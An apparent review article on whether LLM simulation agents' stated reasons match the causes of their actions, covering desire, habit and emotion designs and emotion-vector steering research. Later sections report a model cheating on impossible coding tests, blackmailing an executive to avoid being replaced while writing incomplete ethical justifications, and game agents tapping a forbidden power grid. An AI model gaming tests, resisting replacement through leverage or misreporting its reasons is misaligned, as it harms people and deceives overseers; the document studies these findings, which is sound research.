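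In one test, one model rewrote all the agents' activity sequences in a similar style, and GPT-4o then picked the more human-like sequence from each pair. D2A won 85% of its comparisons with ReAct, 72% with LLMob and 66% with BabyAGI. Read literally, the chart's caption gives these wins to the other agents, but the text is clear that D2A came out ahead. These percentages measure only the agents' activities, not any reasons they gave.

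Dissatisfaction looks like a more direct test of whether desires guide behaviour. When desires started at random values, D2A reduced dissatisfaction further in eight steps than the other three did. It also did so at a simulated party in Central Park, where the agent has three extra desires, including recognition and a sense of superiority. But when every desire started at 5, D2A's lead was no longer significant.

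Three human volunteers also took the test that started at 5, choosing 12 activities for a morning in the house. They reduced dissatisfaction more than any of the agents did, though they saw only a description of the house, not the values of the desires. An ordinary morning of washing, eating and relaxing satisfies many desires even if nobody is trying to improve the numbers. So Alice's falling dissatisfaction doesn't show that she ate because the prompt described her as hungry.

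The test that started from random values gives better evidence, because an ordinary morning doesn't suit every set of values. D2A's advantage in that test suggests that the descriptions, the way it chooses, or both influence its behaviour. However, the language model also helps update the desires. If it overrates meditation, it may forecast a large benefit, pick meditation and then record that benefit. Dissatisfaction will then fall even though meditation did little for Alice. Humanoid Agents had the same kind of error.

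The ablations come closer to the causes:

- **Verbal descriptions.** Without them, D2A satisfied its desires more slowly. The wording therefore seems to affect what the agent does, at least with Llama 3.1.
- **Number of candidates.** With one candidate instead of three, dissatisfaction fell more slowly at first. With five it stayed low. What the model happens to propose is thus part of the cause of a choice.
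- **Planning ahead.** Adding a plan for the next few hours made the results slightly worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent stuck to the plan when its desires had changed.

The comparisons of candidates and planning ran for 42 steps, and the published graphs don't show how much the results varied between runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The planning result is still relevant to whether stated reasons match decisions. In Smallville, an agent that says "I'm hungry" may really be eating because lunch was already in its plan. D2A normally makes a new choice at each step, so a planned lunch can't be the real cause there.

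None of these ablations tests a reason for a single action. The released code has a setting that would help by hiding chosen desires from the agent's prompt. Researchers could run Alice many times with the same low value for hunger, hide it in half the runs, and count how often she goes to the kitchen next. If she went equally often either way, "I'm hungry" would not be a faithful explanation, even if the system as a whole kept her well fed.

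### Habits

All the systems described so far treat an activity as something a character does for a purpose. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, argue that this misses a substantial part of everyday behaviour. People also act out of habit, when something in the situation triggers an action regardless of their goals. A person may drink because a glass of water is in view, or touch their face because they are anxious.

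GEMS starts from 571 habits, each pairing a cue with an action, taken from psychological studies, questionnaires and datasets. A language model picks 30 that suit a character and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. The harness then compares the current situation with the stored cues. If any cues are similar enough, it picks one of their habits at random, favouring close matches and strong habits.

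Meanwhile, the model proposes three actions that would serve the character's current goal. It imagines the consequences of these and of the habitual action, and scores how well each would serve the goal. A formula then makes the choice:

U(a) = w_G · Q(a) + w_H · H(a)

Q(a) is action a's value for the goal, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and H(a) is its strength as a habit. The weight on goals is w_G = ρ(1 − F), where ρ is how strongly the character tends to follow its goals and F is the effect of stress, mental exhaustion and cognitive load. The weight on habits is w_H = 1 − w_G. The character chooses the action with the highest U.

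One of the characters, Michael, has the goal of deep cleaning his house. His ρ is 0.4 and his exhaustion is 5 out of 10. Suppose, using invented values, that organising the bookshelf has a goal value of 0.9 and no habit strength, and that sitting on the sofa has a goal value of 0.1 and a habit strength of 0.5. With F at zero, organising the bookshelf scores higher, by 0.36 to 0.34. At each step, though, his exhaustion has a 37% chance of taking effect and raising F to about 0.6. The weight on goals then drops to 0.16, and sitting on the sofa scores higher, by 0.44 to 0.14.

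In Bao and colleagues' simulation, Michael did sit down first. "I was worn out" would be a reasonable explanation, but it leaves out his habit. Without that habit, he would have gone to the bookshelf, given the example's invented numbers. "I'll clean better after a rest" sounds just as reasonable, but in the example he would choose the sofa even if resting did nothing for the cleaning.

Another character, Adrian, cleans the stove and then adjusts his glasses out of habit. A narrator given only his goal might write that he adjusted them to see the remaining stains. He also checks the refrigerator, which helps with the cleaning but is also one of his habits. If he says he checked it because he was cleaning, that is true, but it may be incomplete if he wouldn't have checked it without the habit.

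Bao and colleagues tested whether a character's state affects its choices by changing the starting values. With stress, exhaustion and cognitive load all at 3, habits made up 41% of actions. Raising one of them to 7 increased this to 53% on average. When the researchers removed F from the formula, the same change made almost no difference (36% and 37%). This is good evidence that the state affects choices through the formula, though it concerns the overall mix of actions. They also had a language model choose among the proposed actions in place of the formula. GPT-5.6 scored the formula's behaviour as more natural, more coherent and a better fit to the character's personality. The method of final selection therefore affects behaviour even when the candidates come from the same sources.

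People also found the habits convincing. Of 53 participants, 35 judged the full system more human-like in its behaviour than a version with goals only, and 43% preferred GEMS to records of real human behaviour. GEMS also beat D2A, but the task suited GEMS better because Bao and colleagues gave it household goals directly, whereas they had to adjust D2A's desires to make it start the same chores.

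A formula makes the final step easy to inspect, but errors can occur in earlier steps. In tests, GEMS retrieved the right habit, or correctly retrieved none, 84.7% of the time. Some of the harder cases included an object that appeared only in a photograph. If a picture of a glass of water triggered the habit of drinking, the agent could plausibly but falsely explain that it drank because it was thirsty.

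People explain their own habits in a similar way. Bao and colleagues cite a study of coffee drinking in which habit and tiredness had about the same effect on how much people drank. The participants attributed their drinking much more to tiredness, even when they were paid for accurate answers. Language models learn from what people write, so they will probably also favour goals and needs when they explain a habit. To avoid this bias, a narrator for GEMS would need the cue that triggered the action and the scores of the alternatives, both of which the harness already has.

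## Emotional states written into the prompt

In GEMS, a formula determines how a character's exhaustion affects its choices. Emotions usually affect choices less directly. The harness stores an emotion, which may be a single label, as in Humanoid Agents, or a set of coordinates. It then describes the emotion in the prompt, and the language model determines how it affects the character's choice.

A common set of dimensions is pleasure, arousal and dominance, each running from −1 to 1. Pleasure measures how pleasant the character's state is, arousal measures how worked up the character is, and dominance measures how much the character feels in control. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. Events change the values, the values return towards zero over time, and the harness puts the current values into words.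 These designs change only the text that the model reads. They don't directly change emotion vectors, which are directions researchers have found in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts.

### Emotions that outlast a conversation

*Sentipolis* adds emotional coordinates to the Smallville design and runs 25 characters through a 12-hour day. Its developers wanted to fix what they call emotional amnesia, in which a character quarrels with a neighbour, then greets them cheerfully an hour later because the prompt doesn't record that the character is still upset.

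The coordinates change at two speeds. After each exchange in a conversation, the model estimates how far it has shifted both speakers' emotions. A slower change comes with reflection, which works as in Smallville except that the model also judges how someone with the character's personality would feel about the conclusions. Meanwhile, the emotion fades:

s(t + Δt) = s(t) · 2^(−Δt/T)

Here s is the set of coordinates and T is the half-life, 120 minutes. If an argument at 9 am leaves a character with a pleasure value of −0.8, the value will be −0.4 by 11 am and −0.2 by 1 pm, unless something else happens. The harness also tags each stored memory with the emotion that accompanied it, so remembering the argument can bring back the anger after the number has faded.

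To put the coordinates into words, the harness finds the three closest matches among about 265,000 speech clips that human listeners had rated for emotion. It gives the model the labels of those clips, recent events and the character's personality. The model writes a paragraph about how the character feels, and the harness includes it in later prompts.

The paragraph contains much more information than the coordinates. Tom Moreno, a shopkeeper, chats with John Lin about a rumour that Sam Moore, whom Tom dislikes, will run for mayor. The chat raises Tom's pleasure from 0.22 to 0.72, and his emotion is labelled "happiness". According to the paragraph, he is happy because he and John both disdain Sam, and he is "eager to dissect the election rumors". If Tom raises the election with his next customer and says he's in a chatty mood, the mood may have helped, but the prompt had already supplied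 the topic and the urge to discuss it.

That afternoon, a reflection makes Tom slightly less pleased, more aroused and more dominant, which is enough to change his label from "happiness" to "surprise". The model then has to describe a surprised man, so it writes that a switch to a backup supplier "caught even him off guard", although Tom and John had arranged the switch themselves. If Tom later says that the switch surprised him, he will be repeating his prompt accurately. But the model made up that reason to fit the label, which came from the nearest clips of other people talking.

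### What the ablations show

Three language models scored conversations from *Sentipolis* and from the original Smallville design. When GPT-5.2 wrote the characters, the average score for emotional continuity rose from 2.3 out of 10 with the Smallville design to 6.6 with *Sentipolis*. Believability also rose with GPT-5.2, but it fell with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The developers suspect that the smaller model treats a description of an emotion as an instruction to overact.

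They also removed one component at a time, with Kimi K2 writing the characters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only judge. The table shows how each removal changed the scores. (The original caption describes the subtraction the other way round, but the text makes the direction clear.)

| Component removed | Continuity | Believability | Empathy | Following social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in memories and prompts | −1.72 | −0.11 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
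| Fading over time | +0.11 | −1.22 | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| Description in words (model gets raw coordinates) | −1.94 | +0.67 | +0.44 | +1.94 |
| Labels from recorded speech | +0.29 | −1.41 | +0.35 | +0.65 |

Continuity seems to depend on how the prompt words the emotion. Giving the model only three numbers was at least as bad for continuity as leaving the emotion out. Characters became less believable if their emotions never faded or if the description wasn't based on human labels.

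Every removal also made the characters more empathetic and better at following social rules. The developers take the full system's extra rule-breaking as a sign of realism, because emotional people sometimes behave badly. They may be right, but the scores don't show whether a character is being understandably short with a neighbour or the model is exaggerating the role.

Removing a component is an intervention, so a change in the score is some evidence that the component affects what the characters say. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one judge, and the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. The judge is also given only the conversations, not the coordinates, so it can't check whether a character who sounds angry has coordinates that indicate anger. Human linguists gave similar scores, but they were also rating conversations.

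The emotion paragraph also retells events. A character who stays cool towards Sam all day may do so because the prompt keeps repeating what Sam did, and perhaps would have even if the prompt hadn't mentioned a feeling. A better test would keep the events the same and change only the emotion. *Sentipolis* cites an experiment of roughly this kind by Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2024), in which switching an agent's emotion changed about half of its decisions in discussions. Some of those decisions might have changed on a rerun anyway, because the model's output is sampled randomly, but chance probably doesn't explain a change that large.

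### A crowd that reacts first and explains afterwards

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulates small crowds in settings such as a concert and a building with an alarm sounding. Every three seconds or so, the harness prompts the model to play one member of the crowd. The prompt gives the agent's personality, situation and goal, what it sees and hears, up to six recent memory notes, and its current emotion as two numbers, valence (another word for pleasure) and arousal. The model answers with a form whose fields come in this order:

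1. the new valence and arousal;
2. a facial expression, gesture, sound and way of moving, plus settings such as speed;
3. private reasoning of up to 25 words;
4. a memory note of up to 15 words.

If the model fills in the form in order, the emotion is already in the text when it picks the expression, and can influence it. The reasoning comes after both, so it can't influence them. If an agent runs for the exit and then writes that it ran because everyone was screaming, it wrote that explanation after choosing to run, though the screaming may well have been the cause. The reasoning can still shape the memory note that follows it, which the harness puts into later prompts, so even a made-up reason can affect what the agent does a few seconds later.

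When the model writes a new emotion, the harness moves the stored one only halfway toward it. If an agent's stored valence is 0 and it writes −0.6, it picks its frightened face right afterward, but its next prompt contains the updated value of −0.3. No rule makes emotions fade, so an agent calms down only when the model writes a calmer emotion.

Durupinar also ran a counterfactual test outside the crowd, varying only the agent's emotion and personality in a harmless scene, with 40 runs for each combination. An anxious agent in a calm state kept a neutral face, made no gestures and usually strolled. In a panicked state, the same agent frowned, moved in an agitated way and shielded itself in all 40 runs, so the emotion in the prompt clearly caused that behaviour. In an emotionally stable agent, panic changed only the walk, from strolling to purposeful. An agent that explains its shielding only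 by its panic therefore leaves out its personality, which was also a cause.

An angry state produced the same frown, agitation and shielding in the anxious agent as panic did. The two states have similar valence and arousal (−0.6 and 0.7 for panic, −0.5 and 0.5 for anger), and the system doesn't store dominance, which might have separated them. The agent's stored emotion would therefore fit its explanation whether it said it had been afraid or furious.

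These results come from gemini-3.1-flash-lite. When an alarm scene replaced the harmless one, it gave the anxious agent a much more unpleasant emotion than the stable agent, while gpt-4o-mini gave both agents equally unpleasant emotions. So with the same prompt, an agent's explanation, "I got upset because I'm an anxious person," could be faithful with one model and false with another.

In the crowd runs, agents in a line of people with no other context were in a state of panic 60% of the time when they could see and hear each other, and 9% when Durupinar hid all such cues. The figure was 31% with only gestures visible and 16% with only faces. Agents saw alarmed gestures more often than frightened faces, which explains part of the difference, but each sighting of a gesture also went with more panic. Durupinar suggests that the agents treat pointing or shielding as evidence of danger, and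 a fearful face as somebody else's feeling. Hiding the cues is good evidence that gestures spread panic, but this explanation of why they do is still a guess, because it relies on what the agents wrote in the reasoning field after they had already reacted.

### A guilty feeling that comes with instructions

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) add emotion to a survival game. Four agents, all run by the same model, try to last 13 turns, and each turn uses one unit of power. They can give one another power, draw on a shared battery, or tap a forbidden grid, which gives them 10 units but takes electricity from hospitals and homes.

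When an agent taps the grid, the harness raises a number called "cortisol", which then falls by a point per turn. While it is high, the prompt includes "I feel a strong sense of guilt", followed by "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second number, "endorphin", rises when agents share power or meet at a discussion table, and the prompt then includes a message about satisfaction and connection to the group.

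The table gives the average number of taps per run, over ten runs, when power was scarce.

| What the prompt contained | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion messages | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Both messages | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Guilt message only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Satisfaction message only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| A standing instruction about both feelings | 8.5 | 20.8 |

The guilt message accounts for most of the reduction. The agents also began to apologise and invite each other to talk. In this game the model writes its reasoning before its action. One agent wrote that its high cortisol was "driving me to rectify this mistake", then invited the others to the table to offer them power. The ablation partly supports the agent's stated reason, since agents without the guilt message tapped the grid far more often.

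But the message names a behaviour as well as a feeling. Telling an agent that it has an impulse to rectify its mistake more or less tells it what to do next, and language models are trained to follow instructions, so the word "guilt" may have had no effect. The message also calls the tap a mistake, which alone could discourage another tap.

In place of the changing cortisol level, Mohammadi and Yavari permanently told some agents that they feel guilt when they tap the grid and have the impulse to rectify their mistake (last row of the table). They describe this instruction as far less effective than the changing level, and for Qwen under scarcity it was. But they tested two models at three levels of scarcity, and in the other five combinations the instruction led to about as many taps as the full system, or fewer. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on an emotion that rises and falls.

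Timing may still matter, because some agents with the standing instruction planned to tap the grid first and make amends later, which is harder to plan if the guilt message appears only after the tap. Storing each episode of guilt as a memory reduced the taps further, to 3.9 for Qwen under scarcity, but those memories also repeated the impulse to correct the mistake.

Researchers could separate the feeling from the instruction by giving some agents only the sentence about guilt and others only the sentence about the impulse. If the impulse sentence alone worked just as well, the explanation "I did it because I felt guilty" would be unfaithful, even though the guilt was in the prompt and the agent wrote about it before acting.

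The same problem affects daily-life simulations. In *Sentipolis*, the paragraph describing John Lin's emotions also includes a plan to "probe further with the next person he meets". If he then questions the next person, he may be following the plan rather than acting on his mood. Durupinar's test reduces this problem by giving the emotion only as numbers. But the prompt still instructs the model to consider its current feelings in every decision, and a note on the form links shielding with alarm.

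Agents without emotion messages gave other reasons, and some were wrong. On turn 5 of one run, an agent wrote that its power was "dangerously low" and tapped the grid, although its 16 units were enough to last until the end of the game. Agents run by Gemini still tapped the grid 24.7 times per run when they started with 30 units, more than twice what they needed, compared with 36.0 times when power was scarce. Scarcity explains some of the tapping but not all of it, so an agent that says it needed the power to survive is giving an incomplete explanation.

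### Emotions that change what an agent wants

Emotion can also affect a decision by changing the agent's goal. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent*, use this design for six food-delivery riders who work for 30 simulated days. The riders' emotions come from simple arithmetic:

pleasure = k_p · (I_t − I_(t−1))

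arousal = k_a · (H_t − H_(t−1))

Here, I is the rider's income, H is stamina, and k_p and k_a are constants. A rider is pleased when income goes up, even if it is still low. Dominance depends on how the rider's income ranks against other riders' incomes. The harness matches the coordinates to one of seven labels, such as "sadness" or "surprise".

The harness re-evaluates the rider's objective only when the rider's emotion changes. Suppose a rider focused on income goes from sadness to surprise. The harness then checks income, stamina and rank, identifies stamina as the problem, and makes health the priority. It adds the rewritten objective to the prompt, and the model decides whether to accept the next order.

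If the rider turns down the order and says it was tired, it names a real cause but leaves out the trigger, which was a change of emotion to surprise. Without that change, the rider would have kept chasing income with the same low stamina. "I was surprised" would be an odd reason to give, but the change contributed to the decision regardless of what the surprise was about.

Ma and colleagues report that the riders' behaviour fits their emotions. The behaviour could fit even if the emotions had no effect, because the harness calculates them from income and stamina, which can influence the decisions directly. A counterfactual test would let income and stamina vary as usual but keep the emotions from changing.

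The design also relies on stated reasons. The model writes a rationale for each decision, and the harness stores it. Another model later reads the rationale to judge how much emotion influenced the decision, which helps determine whether the memory is worth using again. If a rider mentions its sadness only because it makes a good story, the harness may keep the memory as an emotional decision and use it to guide the next decision.

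### Too little anger

All these designs assume that the model will express an emotion about as strongly as a person would. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) tested this with 537 simulated Americans and Canadians. Each had a personality, moral values and a political leaning. A table of weights turned the personality into baseline levels for eight emotions, which were then adjusted for the agent's stance on a news event and the event's importance.

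The agents reproduced several patterns in Facebook users' reactions to events such as the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the US Supreme Court ruling on abortion. These included some differences between age groups, but the agents expressed less anger than the users did. People who click a reaction on Facebook may be angrier than those who scroll past, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were less angry than the public as a whole.

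If the same thing happens in a simulated town, the model might tone down only what a character says, so that the character storms out of a party and says it was a little tired, which would hide the real cause. Or the model might tone down the behaviour as well, so that the character stays and says it wasn't very angry. Its stated reason would then match its decision, but a person in the same position would have left. Marigliano and colleagues measured expressed emotion, so we can't tell from their result which would happen. Researchers would have to vary the anger in the prompt and measure both how often the character leaves and how angry it sounds.

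## Emotion representations inside the language model

Describing a character as angry in a prompt can affect what the character does only through the calculations inside the language model. Researchers can measure and change some of these calculations while the model runs, so they can test whether an emotion explains a character's behavior without relying on what the model writes. So far, the evidence comes mostly from AI assistants and economic games, not from simulated towns.

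In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They think of the assistant that users talk to as a character the model writes, like a character in a novel. If they are right, their findings should apply to simulated agents better than most research on assistants does.

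### How to find an emotion vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers for every token. An emotion vector is a list of the same length, so researchers can compare it with the activity or add it to the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues made 171 emotion vectors, from "afraid" to "worthless", in four steps.

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a nervous character might wipe his palms on his jeans.
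2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left what was particular to, say, the nervous stories.
4. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main ways in which it varied, and removed those from every vector. This reduces confounds, such as differences in topic or style, though some probably remain.

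The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became more dangerous.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on two small open models and found similar vectors. In both, the vectors again differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and this difference matched human ratings about as well as in Claude (correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.81). The match for arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. The paper didn't test whether the vectors affect behaviour.

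### What happens when researchers add an emotion

A vector that is active during a decision may still have no influence on it. Steering tests this by changing the activity directly:

h′ = h + s · n · v

Here h is the activity at a token, v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, n is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and s is the strength. A negative s reduces the emotion.

In their first test, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between every pair. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the type of rating used in chess. They then steered the model with an emotion vector while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model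 had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

The strength in this test was 0.5, which is high. When the researchers asked the model, at the same strength, to describe helping to defraud elderly people, the "blissful" version wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

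To measure cheating, the researchers gave the model seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could either admit this or find a way to cheat. As the researchers raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Raising the "calm" vector over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

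They also steered an early version of the model in a scenario where it works as an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs, in 72% of runs steered toward "desperate" at a strength of +0.05, and in none of the runs steered toward "calm" at the same strength.

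Other emotions had less obvious effects. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. A little anger increased blackmail, but at +0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage.

Evidence from agents that play games is less consistent. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models in games about cooperation, trust and bidding. The emotions changed the models' choices, but the changes were often unstable and sometimes went the opposite way from what people do. At least in small models, a vector named after an emotion may therefore not affect choices the way that emotion does in people.

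### Cheating without visible emotion

One of the seven coding tasks was to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that ordinary code could not meet for the longest list. Without steering, the model cheated 30% of the time. With "desperate" steering at +0.05 it cheated every time, and at −0.05 it never cheated.

The text from a steered run reads like ordinary programming. The model writes that Python's built-in sum is the fastest method. After the last test fails, it examines the test data and finds that most of the lists are evenly spaced, so a formula can give their totals. Its code checks ten numbers in the list and then applies the formula, which would give wrong answers for many other lists. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion in this text.

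The stated reasons were true, since the ordinary method was too slow and the formula did pass the tests. But they were just as true in the runs where the model didn't cheat. The researchers raised the cheating rate from 30% to 100% by changing only the "desperate" vector, so an explanation that mentions only the time limit and the evenly spaced lists omits a major cause.

Reducing "calm" by the same amount also made the model cheat every time, but this time the emotion showed in its writing. The model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT", asked in capitals whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. A reader relying on tone would have noticed that something was affecting the model in this case, but would have missed it in the first.

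This example is limited because the researchers added the desperation from outside, so nothing in the text had caused it. In a normal run, the text usually contains whatever activates the vector, so a reader might notice it. However, the vector also became more active in an unsteered run as the model's attempts kept failing, and subtracting it stopped the cheating. The vector therefore probably plays some part in ordinary cheating.

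It is also unclear how often the emotion stays hidden. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a short summary of the research, says only that it does in some cases. In the blackmail scenario, the same vector produced openly frantic reasoning about having one chance to survive.

A model's stated reasons can also mislead by being incomplete. Reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and in one such run the model argued confidently that its actions were ethical, partly because "preserving marriages from infidelity has moral value". The model wrote this argument before it acted, so the argument may have contributed to the choice. But a reader would take it for the whole explanation, although it leaves out the reduced nervousness.

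If this happens in a simulated town, a shopkeeper who has failed three times to balance the till might write a sensible note about rounding and then falsify the accounts. The note could be accurate and still omit what led the shopkeeper to falsify them. People who check written reasoning for omissions usually look for facts in the prompt that the model didn't mention, but an emotion vector need not correspond to any words in the prompt.

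### Emotions that follow the text

The emotion vectors in Claude change much faster than a person's emotions usually do, because they mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to write. When Claude tells a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may go back to representing the assistant's. In conversations, their activity just before a reply predicted the emotion in the reply (a correlation of 0.87) better than their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

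The model also uses these emotion vectors for characters other than the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set for whoever is speaking and a largely separate set for the other person in the conversation. Both sets worked in much the same way whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". So if the model writes a conversation between two neighbours, it may use the same "angry" vector for whichever one is speaking.

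The researchers also looked for a lasting mood. They wrote dialogues in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to recognise the emotion from the model's activity. It did well on similar dialogues, identifying the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the classifier most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

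The model might still store a lasting mood in a form the method can't detect. It also may not need one, because it can infer from the text that a character is upset each time this matters. The character would then seem to have a steady mood even though no part of the model's activity stayed constant.

None of this requires the model to feel anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about whether it does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes their evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the vectors change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. To study whether an agent's reasons are faithful, we only need the vectors to affect its choices.

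### The recorded emotion and the active one

An agent in a simulated town can therefore have two kinds of emotion, which may not match. One is the record the harness keeps, such as the pleasure, arousal and dominance values in *Sentipolis*. The other is the model's internal activity as it writes each decision.

Suppose a shopkeeper quarrels with a neighbour at 9 am, and the record still lists him as angry two hours later. A customer asks to pay next week, and the shopkeeper refuses and says he was in a bad mood. His reason matches the record, but the "angry" vector may have been almost inactive when the model wrote the refusal, perhaps because the model was working out how much the customer already owed. Conversely, the record might list him as calm while a string of failures in the text activates the "desperate" vector, as it did in the coding task.

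Researchers could test his explanation by keeping the prompt the same and subtracting the "angry" vector while the model decides. If he then usually agreed to wait for the money, anger inside the model would have been a cause of his refusal. If he still refused, the word "angry" in the prompt might have worked in another way, for instance as an instruction to play a difficult man. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart by changing only the record.

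Sofroniew and colleagues also found vectors for what they call emotion deflection, which are active when the situation implies an emotion that the character doesn't express. One for anger was active while the model wrote its politely worded blackmail email. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed anyone, so this activity doesn't show that hidden anger drove the blackmail.

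### Hunger, tiredness and pain

Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent states such as hunger and fatigue, but they tested emotions instead because assistants express them more often. The two categories overlap, since their list of 171 words includes "tired", "sleepy" and "worn out". The list contains three of the five adjectives that Humanoid Agents uses for unmet needs ("tired", "lonely" and "bored") but not "hungry" or "unwell". A vector for "tired" shows that the model has the concept, but not that the concept causes a character to go to bed.

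During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and had to be efficient. This is close to a need running low, as in The Energy Society, where agents use up energy with every token they write. But the researchers didn't steer the vector here, so it may not have changed what the model did next.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) studied a direction for pain, which is closer to hunger than most emotions are. He added this direction to the activity of three open models while they answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. In a separate test, he had one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction added and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction added.

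But when Ferrara added the pain direction to Qwen2.5-32B, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Half of these used a version with extra training meant to stop it denying feelings. A simple classifier could still tell pain from sadness almost perfectly from the model's activity, so the model had the information but didn't use it in its answers. After Ferrara trained the models to report the state, they did so correctly every time, even on new tasks.

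In these trials, he stopped steering before the models wrote their reports, so he repeated the test with the steering left on, at about the strength used in earlier work on the pain direction. No version of any model named pain more than 1.9% of the time.

"Pain" may not be quite the right name for this direction. When Ferrara steered another model, Llama 3.1 8B, it wrote that it was guilty or worthless and never used a word for physical pain. But a wrong name can't explain the whole result, because in the main experiment the version of Qwen2.5-32B without extra training reported in all 17,640 of its answers that nothing had changed.

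Claude did somewhat better when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it with emotion vectors and asked how it felt. Each vector made the matching emotion word more likely, but the full answers reflected the emotion only weakly. Under the "desperate" vector, Claude said it was functional and responsive. Lin and colleagues also had mixed results when they steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and had them pick their emotion from seven labels. Even at the most effective strength, the intended label came first in only 29 of 88 layers for anger and 7 for fear.

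An agent's statement in a simulated town that it isn't hungry or upset is therefore weak evidence about what is active inside the model. Ferrara's experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may report such states better. Unlike the experiments, a simulation normally describes the need in the prompt, so the agent can repeat the description without any access to its internal activity.

### Steering agents in social simulations

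Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, applied these methods to agents based on Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to let social scientists see why an agent behaves as it does and adjust one trait at a time. The tasks were two economic games and two tests of creativity, so the results are only indirectly relevant to daily life.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder and steering. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Because so few are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can name. Another language model names each feature after examining the text that activates it. The autoencoder in this study has 65,536 features. To steer the model, researchers turn a feature up or down, convert the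 list back into activity, and let the model continue.

A linear probe starts from a trait that the researchers have already chosen. They collect examples with and without the trait and fit a set of weights that separates them:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activity, w the weights and b a constant. A high score means the activity resembles that for the examples with the trait. Adding w to the activity steers the model towards the trait.

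In the lottery game, an agent can take 50 tokens for certain or gamble on an even chance of winning a prize that varies in size. A person who doesn't mind risk would switch to the gamble when the prize passes 100. Fan and colleagues compared steering with persona prompts, which describe the kind of person the model is playing.

| What the researchers changed | Prize at which agents switched to the gamble |
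|---|---|
| Nothing | About 125 |
| Persona, "barely risky" | No clear change |
| Persona, "slightly risky" | 20 to 25 |
| Risk features, moderate | From about 75 |
| Risk features, stronger | 65 to 70 |
| Probe for risk-taking | Set by the researchers, from about 30 to 200 |

Persona prompts had either no effect or a very large one, while steering allowed gradual changes. With the probe, the agents switched within about 2 tokens of the target on average.

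The "slightly risky" agents gambled for a prize of 25 tokens when they could have had 50 for certain. Even someone who loves risk would have no reason to do that, so the agents were probably just picking the option that suited their persona. If one of them explained that it enjoys taking chances, that would fit the prompt but not describe how it chose.

The persona prompt changed the agents' choices far more than steering did, yet the three most active features were almost the same with or without it. These features concerned comparing probabilities, selecting from a set of options and the set-up of experiments. They describe the task well but don't explain why the agents began to gamble. Other highly active features seem irrelevant, such as one for the Russian word for "brick" when agents were listing uses for a brick.

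Steering gives better evidence than a list, but the researchers may still have mislabelled what they steered. Fan and colleagues trained the risk probe on the agents' own choices, and agents mostly gambled when the prize was large, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise a large prize. Steering with the probe would increase gambling whether it made the agent bolder or made it act as if there were more to win.

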